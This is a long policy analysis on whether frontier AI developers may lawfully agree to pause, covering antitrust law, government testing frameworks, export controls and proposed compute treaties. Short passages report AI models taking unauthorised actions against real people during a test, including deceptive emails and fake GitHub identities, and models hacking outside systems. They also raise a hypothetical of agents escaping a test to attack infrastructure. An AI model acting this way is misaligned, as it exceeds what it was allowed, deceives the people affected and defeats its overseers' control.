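An agreement among AI developers to pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop making and releasing products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's view that such limits on output are "ordinarily condemned" without an inquiry into their effects.

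He also explains that the legal risk depends on which version of coordinated pausing developers choose. A company that pauses by itself under public pressure faces little legal risk. A direct contract between developers to pause is much riskier. If each company instead signs only with a shared auditor that applies objective tests, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

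The Supreme Court has sometimes weighed the effects of an output limit instead of banning it outright. It did so in a 1984 case about televised college football because sports teams need common rules to have a product to sell. The college athletic association still lost. AI developers could argue that their market needs shared restraints to survive, but the comparison is weak because they have sold AI models for years without such restraints.

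An official request might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal government approval does not make a price-fixing scheme legal. If two AI companies agreed with each other to stop a line of research because the NSA had asked them to, they would need a better legal basis than the request.

### Why a credible pause also proves an agreement

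Developers will trust a joint pause only if everyone commits to it, reports failed tests, accepts inspections and faces a penalty for cheating. A price-fixing cartel needs much the same terms to stop its members from cheating. These terms would also help someone suing the developers under competition law. The commitment proves that an agreement exists, the reports show that competitors communicated about their products, and the inspections and penalties show that they meant to enforce the agreement.

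A vaguer understanding would be harder to prove in court but would give each company less reason to believe the others had stopped.

In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over conduct that fell far short of a formal pause. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making paid subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their main evidence is that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, publicly supported Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day he published it. They also cite the statement that employees of leading AI companies signed in July.

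The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. That makes the case harder to win, because the July statement mostly asked for government action and nobody in September committed to a specific limit. But the complaint draws on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), so company lawyers have a reason to discourage executives from discussing pacing, even in public.

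### Why "it was for safety" is a weak defence

If a court agreed to weigh the effects of a pause, the developers would want to argue that it had lowered the risk of a catastrophe. The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* makes that argument difficult. The society's ethical code barred engineers from competing on price for a job. The society defended the rule by saying that low bids would lead to careless engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Act's basic policy.

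The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An AI developer that defends an agreement to stop racing on the grounds that racing is dangerous is making nearly the same argument that the Court rejected from the engineers.

Developers could instead argue that a common safety test makes competition work better, because buyers cannot easily judge the safety of AI models themselves. This could help justify a release standard, but it is less persuasive for a pause, which leaves buyers with fewer new models to compare. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people outside the market. However, a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

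### The position in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement between developers to pause AI development could fall into several of these categories. The European Commission can fine a company that violates Article 101 up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

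European law does, however, offer a route to approval that American law lacks. Under Article 101(3), companies can defend even a serious restriction if they meet four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restriction is indispensable.
- The companies still face competition for a substantial part of their products.

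In 1999, the Commission used an earlier version of this provision to let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because lower pollution would benefit society. This is a useful precedent for a minimum safety standard but a weaker one for a pause, because the manufacturers gave up their worst machines and could still compete with better ones, while AI developers would hold back their best models. It would also be hard for a pause that included every leading developer to meet the fourth condition.

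The EU automatically exempts many joint research agreements, on the grounds that companies with complementary skills can make more progress together. For competitors, this exemption normally applies only if their combined market share is 25% or less, which would probably exclude OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acting together. It also generally does not cover agreements to limit output. The EU's competition chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, so she may be hard to persuade that they should compete less.

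### How governments could make safety agreements lawful

| Remedy | What it could cover | Who could still sue | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Information sharing, testing and perhaps standards | States and private parties | The agencies can withdraw them |
| Advance review letter | One specific plan | States, private parties and, later, the agencies | Often takes months |
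| Safe harbour in law | Sharing and joint delays that meet set conditions | Anyone, if the companies cannot prove they qualify | Could hide collusion |
| Law that orders a pause | The pause itself | Nobody, for obeying the law | Congress has to agree on one |

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. They opened a joint inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, and several research groups asked them to cover AI safety. The agencies were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they had announced no new guidelines by early December.

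New guidelines would probably help more with small, frequent exchanges than with a pause. Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, supports protection for joint research but would exclude any bare agreement to limit output. Felstead wants the agencies to explain when a pause would be judged by its effects instead of banned outright. Even that guidance would not prevent private parties or states from suing.

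A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a review letter saying whether the department would currently challenge it. The FTC offers a similar review. These reviews are usually slow, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the Justice Department quickly cleared several joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicine. Singh, writing in the competition-policy publication *ProMarket*, thinks such a review could also limit what companies share and for how long. The process would suit a shared auditor or a testing standard, which companies can plan months ahead, much better than a vulnerability they need to fix within a day.

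In July 2026, one senator and one representative from each party introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would create a safe harbour for companies that share information, help one another or jointly delay AI development or release to address certain risks. These include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious threats to critical infrastructure, distillation by companies in China and a few other countries, loss of the ability to oversee or switch off AI, and dangerous self-improvement.

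The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. They would also need internal controls on how staff used what they learned, and would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the danger worse, even if the companies meant well. People who helped to develop the proposal wrote in Just Security that these conditions make abuse highly unlikely.

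The requirement that safety be the only purpose is strict. If four developers paused after one of their models failed a hacking test, a single email welcoming the money saved on chips could put their legal protection in doubt. This strictness would deter abuse, but it could also leave honest companies unsure whether they were protected.

Congress passed an exemption of this kind for cybersecurity in 2015, 20 months after the agencies' 2014 statement. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had tried a faster route by attaching an AI exemption to the annual defence bill.

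If Congress required every frontier developer to pause when a model crossed a set threshold, companies would not need to agree with one another. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would work this way. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Congress or an agency would also have to choose the thresholds, so it could not leave the hardest decisions to the companies.

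### Whether an exemption would shelter collusion

AI companies could profit from a joint slowdown even if it did nothing for safety. Training a new model is expensive, and each company pays for it largely because its rivals do. If they all stopped, they could save on chips while customers kept paying for existing models.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson fears that the leading companies want protection from new competitors. Speaking personally, he said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His doubts carry some weight because he does not oppose all cooperation between rivals; as a commissioner in 2024, he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an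 exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

Singh's example is Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives defenders early access to a model. Google could use the model to secure its browser before smaller browser makers could, and the security firm CrowdStrike got access while many of its smaller competitors did not. The members also share information with each other. Singh worries that large companies could use safety as an excuse to keep valuable technology among themselves. Singh also recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared did not occur.

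Supporters of an exemption accept much of this criticism and propose to limit it. They would protect only cooperation on named risks, make companies prove their purpose and let the Justice Department intervene. The protection in the July bill would also apply to small developers, which have fewer lawyers and no place in the Frontier Model Forum. These limits deal fairly well with secret collusion but less well with entrenchment, because even an honest pause can preserve the leaders' advantage. Requiring companies to publish its terms, set an end date and let an independent body choose the restart conditions would reduce that problem.

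Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance or review letters. One preferred advance regulation to agreements between companies. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition.

The companies disagree about how much antitrust relief they need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions, while Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety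 work than the debate suggests.

Altman and Miller are probably right about vulnerabilities and most testing. Antitrust risk calls for care there, but commercial secrecy and personal rivalries may hold companies back just as much. Competition law is a real obstacle to a binding pause, and the US government has shown little interest in removing it. One American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, but the administration later dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor the FTC had announced approval of a joint slowdown.

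## Voluntary accords and pre-release testing arranged by governments

A government can coordinate AI developers without passing a law by bringing them together to make promises, arranging to test each company's models, and keeping stronger legal powers in reserve. The US government did all three in 2026. Testing agreements with the government avoid part of the antitrust problem because the companies promise nothing to their rivals.

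### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a policy on how it would test its models for severe risks and what level of risk it would not accept. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set the levels themselves, and nobody was assigned to check them.

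METR later counted 12 companies with published policies, although 20 had promised one. Publishing a policy is the easiest of these promises to check, but the commitments included no penalty for breaking it. The promise to stop is harder to assess, because a company has to stop only if it finds a risk unacceptable. A company can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general commitment to pause.

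### Testing agreements and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government but cannot require anyone to provide them. Its official mandate is to make voluntary agreements with companies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. MeriTalk reports that the first agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

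By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can also see capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

Testing models in this way can itself cause harm. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and turned off key safety filters. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails.

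An early draft of President Trump's June order would have required 90 days of testing before release, according to The Next Web. The White House scrapped that version in May. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, relies on his general authority under the Constitution and federal law. That authority lets him direct federal agencies, but it does not by itself require a private company to hand over a model.

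According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability. They also had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Early access is meant to help the partners strengthen their computer security. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release usually follows the partner phase, so the total wait before release can exceed 30 days.

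Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or approval process. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats this. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen might stay below the threshold if its hacking ability was ordinary.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

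On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted separately from it to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban included the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), so it switched off both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

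The order was an "is informed" letter, which the government uses to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, its legal basis was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. The technology site All Things How attributes the decision to another company's claim that it had found a jailbreak for Mythos, and reports that the letter did not specify the security concern.

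According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a possible "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a process set out in a statute.

About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use the technology again, Tech Policy Press reported. On 30 June, after 18 days, the department withdrew the licence requirement completely, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

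Lawyers disagree about whether the Commerce Department had this power. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. But someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, not its weights. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the letter targeted the models themselves, although BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. The withdrawal ended the dispute but left the legal question open, so the government could try the same thing again.

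### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on or shortly before 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

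The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing supports this, since the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force when OpenAI limited its launch. OpenAI may also have had other reasons, including the one Fenwick gives, which is that the federal government is an important customer for many developers.

On 4 August, the White House presented the voluntary framework required by the June order to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They agreed to it, but the administration did not publish the text. Nolan's sources and other press reports give the main points:

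- It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- Reviewers keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The company's own employees have limited access.

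The limit on employees could matter for recursive self-improvement because it makes researchers wait to use a new model. A complete 30-day ban would delay research by six days if the model would have made their work 25% faster, and by 15 days if it would have doubled their speed. However, the review begins when a model is almost ready for customers, and by then the company may have used it internally for months. Like other late tests, the review would probably have missed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in.

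### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump now prefers that term to "artificial intelligence"). The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

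*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, including a page of signatures, that calls for four layers of controls at companies that train and deploy frontier models.

| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | The developer | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems |
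| Internal check | A team inside the company | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix problems |
| External check | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Oversight | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but committed to them either way. None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI or sets a level of danger at which it must stop.

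The layers address a real weakness in how companies handle safety warnings. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team would make such warnings harder to ignore, but every layer depends on people the company employs, hires or appoints.

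No government body has a role in the four layers. The accord creates no new legal duties, so a company that skipped the outside audit would mainly risk its reputation. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". The vice president stressed that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The same day, Senate opponents blocked a bill to make safety reviews mandatory.

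The six companies could also face antitrust risk if they used the regular meetings to agree on release dates, and Trump's signature would probably not protect them.

### What voluntary arrangements do well and badly

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. Officials went from the June order to a framework in about two months, while the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for customer checks was still unfinished a year later. Agencies can also change a classified test without asking Congress, which is useful when AI's hacking skills are improving fast.

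Government testers may also learn things that private auditors cannot, because they can compare a model's abilities with classified information about foreign hackers or weapons programmes. Companies may be more willing to give a model without safeguards to a government partner than to a regulator that could fine them for what it finds.

Companies' voluntary practices may also partly determine what legislators can later require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. This could also mean that the laws require little that companies were not already doing.

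The secrecy of the August framework is harder to defend. Officials could publish who makes the decision, how long it can take and how a company can appeal without revealing the test. There is good reason to keep the test classified, since a company could train its model to pass it and attackers could learn from the questions. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the framework. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give one political party's organisation early access to a model and deny it to the other's. It has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

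Smaller developers have a different complaint. Only a handful of companies attended when officials explained the framework, and open-weight models appear to be outside it. Some open-weight developers may benefit from not having to wait for a review, but others fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The gap is also a safety problem, because a government can order a company to switch off a closed model, as it did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Testing before release therefore matters most for the models the framework seems to leave out. The strongest of these are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for it.

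### What happens when a company refuses

The table compares the consequences under voluntary arrangements with those under binding rules.

| Arrangement | Example of refusal | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publishing no safety policy | Bad publicity |
| CAISI agreements | Withholding a model | The government learns less |
| August framework | Releasing a covered model without review | No known penalty, but possibly an export-control letter |
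| White House accord | Skipping the outside audit | Bad publicity |
| Export-control letter | Serving foreign users without a licence | Fines, and possibly prison for a deliberate violation |
| California's SB 53 | Publishing no safety framework | A fine of up to $1 million |
| EU AI Act | Denying the European Commission access to a model | A fine of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

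A voluntary arrangement can influence AI companies at least as much as a binding law. At its March 2026 rate, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every 18 minutes, so California's maximum fine alone would hardly deter it. The export-control letter took two of its best models off the market for 18 days, and the possibility of another letter probably makes companies more willing to cooperate.

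However, companies can read California's law before they act and know that it applies equally to their rivals. Nobody outside the government could have predicted the June letter from the order signed ten days earlier. Anthropic had also been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, so its supporters could see the suspension as retaliation. The Center for American Progress accepts that the suspension may have been legitimate. If officials can use a power against any company they choose, companies may obey without becoming safer, because they can protect themselves by pleasing officials as well as by improving their models.

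Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, also calls the administration's approach "de facto licensing". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace that approach with a power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It names the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts to address some of these issues. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public can see and question its decisions.

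Even a mandatory review may not stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before developers release them but would not let it block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up.

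CAISI would find it difficult to keep up. If five developers each released a covered model every five weeks, it would have to evaluate 52 a year, more than the roughly 40 it had completed in total by May 2026. Letting CAISI hold a model until it finished its review would close this loophole, but a shortage of testers would then delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

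## International agreements to cap computing power

White House accords and American laws do not bind developers in Beijing, so a limit that covered every leading developer would need an agreement between governments. Such an agreement could cap computing power because it is the part of AI development that inspectors could most easily measure.

### How a compute treaty would work

Proposals for such a treaty usually have five parts:

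1. Governments declare where their AI chips are.
2. They move large groups of chips into sites that foreign inspectors can visit.
3. They ban training runs above a set number of operations.
4. Inspectors check what the declared chips are doing and look for undeclared ones.
5. Members punish breaches and keep chips away from countries that stay out.

The idea of an international cap on computing power comes from arms control. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed version so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. Their treaty would last until researchers know how to control AI far more capable than people, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.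 They accept that governments are not ready to sign the treaty, and they say their numbers are guesses.

The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, and a technical body under it would run the inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years, so other countries would have to join or go without chips. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could admit international inspectors under a separate arrangement without being a party to the treaty, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

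### The draft's caps in hardware

The table converts the draft's limits into H100s running at 40% of peak speed, with rental at $2 per chip-hour.

| Rule | Limit | Equivalent | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest new training run | 10^24 FLOP | 290 H100s for 100 days | $1.4 million to rent |
| Largest further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | 29 H100s for 100 days | $140,000 to rent |
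| Level above which a run needs approval | 10^22 FLOP | 3 H100s for 100 days | $14,000 to rent |
| Largest cluster outside a monitored site | 16 H100s | Two eight-chip servers | $500,000 to buy |

Training GPT-6 Astra took about 940 times as much compute as the largest training run the draft would allow. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but nobody could legally train another on that scale without an exemption, such as one for medical technology or self-driving cars.

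For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list.

The cluster limit also covers memory, at 1,280 gigabytes, which would affect people who only want to run a model. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, so anyone running it in that form would need a monitored site.

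Governments would have 120 days to find, register and gather every cluster above the limit. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a country could not hide chips by claiming they were broken. The deadline looks very optimistic, because most of the world's AI chips are outside the giant sites that are easiest to find.

Scher and colleagues set the cap low partly because better training methods would make it less effective. They would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Many of those people would have to give up their current work.

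The low cap is also hard to check. A secret run at the cap would draw only about 0.4 megawatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images or electricity records. If 1% of the world's chips were missing from the register, those chips could carry out about 1,500 such runs at once.

The draft's focus on training may also be out of date. It rests on the hope that governments would act before anyone built a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. According to the draft, governments would have to control inference too after that point. Astra's hacking ability and the faster research METR found at Anthropic suggest that this point is close or already past. A treaty written now would therefore need limits on inference, which inspectors do not yet know how to verify.

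If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI projects. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable. But surprise inspections need approval from the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Unless other provisions override that rule, China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites, and the other would have to rely on its spies.

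### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a way to restrain states without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back from building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project if it seemed close to succeeding. The rivals might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training run, hack the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre.

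This approach requires no signed agreement, but at least two states must be able to observe and damage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, so that the threat of sabotage is less likely to cause an accidental war. They also recommend building data centres away from cities and giving rivals enough information to recognise harmless projects.

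Deterrence works best when everyone can recognise the act it is meant to prevent. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce a decisive advantage may look much like one that will produce a better chatbot. A state that attacked too early could start a war over a commercial product. If it waited too long, its rival might already have copied the finished model to other sites.

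Sabotage also does little to prevent accidents. Two states could advance at the same speed, giving neither a reason to attack the other, until one lost control of its AI. A compute treaty addresses that danger directly because its cap applies even when neither state is ahead. The treaty would still need some threat of force against a government that openly broke it, but that government would have a clear limit and a chance to explain itself before force was used.

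### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far taken a third approach, making narrow deals on incidents and military use. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had run an earlier round in Geneva in 2024, under the Biden administration.

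At those September meetings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a channel for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that the two sides had agreed to set up the channel and meet again in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which were almost identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

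A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents built by a Chinese company escaped from a test and attacked American power companies, a quick warning from Beijing could persuade Washington that the attack was an accident and help engineers stop it. But by mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the hotline or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

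In a speech reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Former American officials told Chow (2026), for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

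Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Russian edition of Xinhua's official report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). But Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The leaders are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

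None of these agreements limits how either country trains AI. The promise on military decisions would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or approved it without thinking.

| Design | Who must join | What holds it together | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute treaty | The United States and China first, then nearly every country with AI chips | Inspections, access to chips and the threat of sanctions or force | Secret clusters, better training methods or a blocked inspection |
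| Narrow deals | The United States and China | Both gain and neither gives up much | One side stays silent in a crisis, or the danger falls outside the deal |
| Threatened sabotage | Nobody formally, but at least two states able to attack | Fear of losing an expensive project | A misjudged attack, a hidden project or an accident |

Scher and colleagues would build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The hotline could be one of these. Each country could then usefully declare its largest data centres, which the other probably knows about already.

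### Chips as a bargaining tool

American export controls could help bring China into a treaty. China wants better chips than it can make, so the United States could offer such chips in exchange for declarations and inspections. The MIRI draft treaty relies on the same kind of pressure by allowing only members to own large clusters. Amodei welcomes the hotline but would keep the export controls in place during any talks.

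Export controls on chips give Washington leverage only if it is willing to relax them. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept the controls out of the September talks on incident alerts. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they can already buy under licence. Blackwell chips would be a more attractive offer, but the AI Overwatch Act would rule that out for now.

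Critics argue that the controls make Chinese leaders distrust any American proposal for limits. Chinese commentators quoted in Asia Times believe Washington sought AI talks because it feared losing its lead. Inspectors can confirm that the United States is complying with an agreement, but not that it proposed the agreement for safety reasons.

The remote-access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, which provides a small test of this argument. Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety, so the controls have not made talks impossible. But the meeting's results required little of either side. Disputes over chips remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Those disputes would matter far more in a negotiation about giving up models or admitting inspectors.

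The terms of a treaty could partly ease Chinese suspicions. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent because it required countries to scrap warships they already had. It also allowed Japan only three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States, which many Japanese officers resented, and Japan withdrew in the 1930s. A treaty that fixed China's share of the world's chips at today's level could cause similar resentment. An equal cap on training runs would restrict American companies more, because they would have to leave more compute unused. That would give China good reason to favor the cap but make the treaty harder to pass in Washington.

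### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | They need rare materials from specialised plants | Big clusters are visible, but their calculations are not |
| Number of actors | Nine states have them | A few companies lead, but dozens could train a model above 10^24 FLOP |
| Commercial value | Almost none for the weapons themselves | Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026 |

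Chinese experts have raised the first two differences. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) contrasts missile silos, which inspectors can see, with training that a company can hide inside a private data centre. It also argues that no pause could cover thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups.

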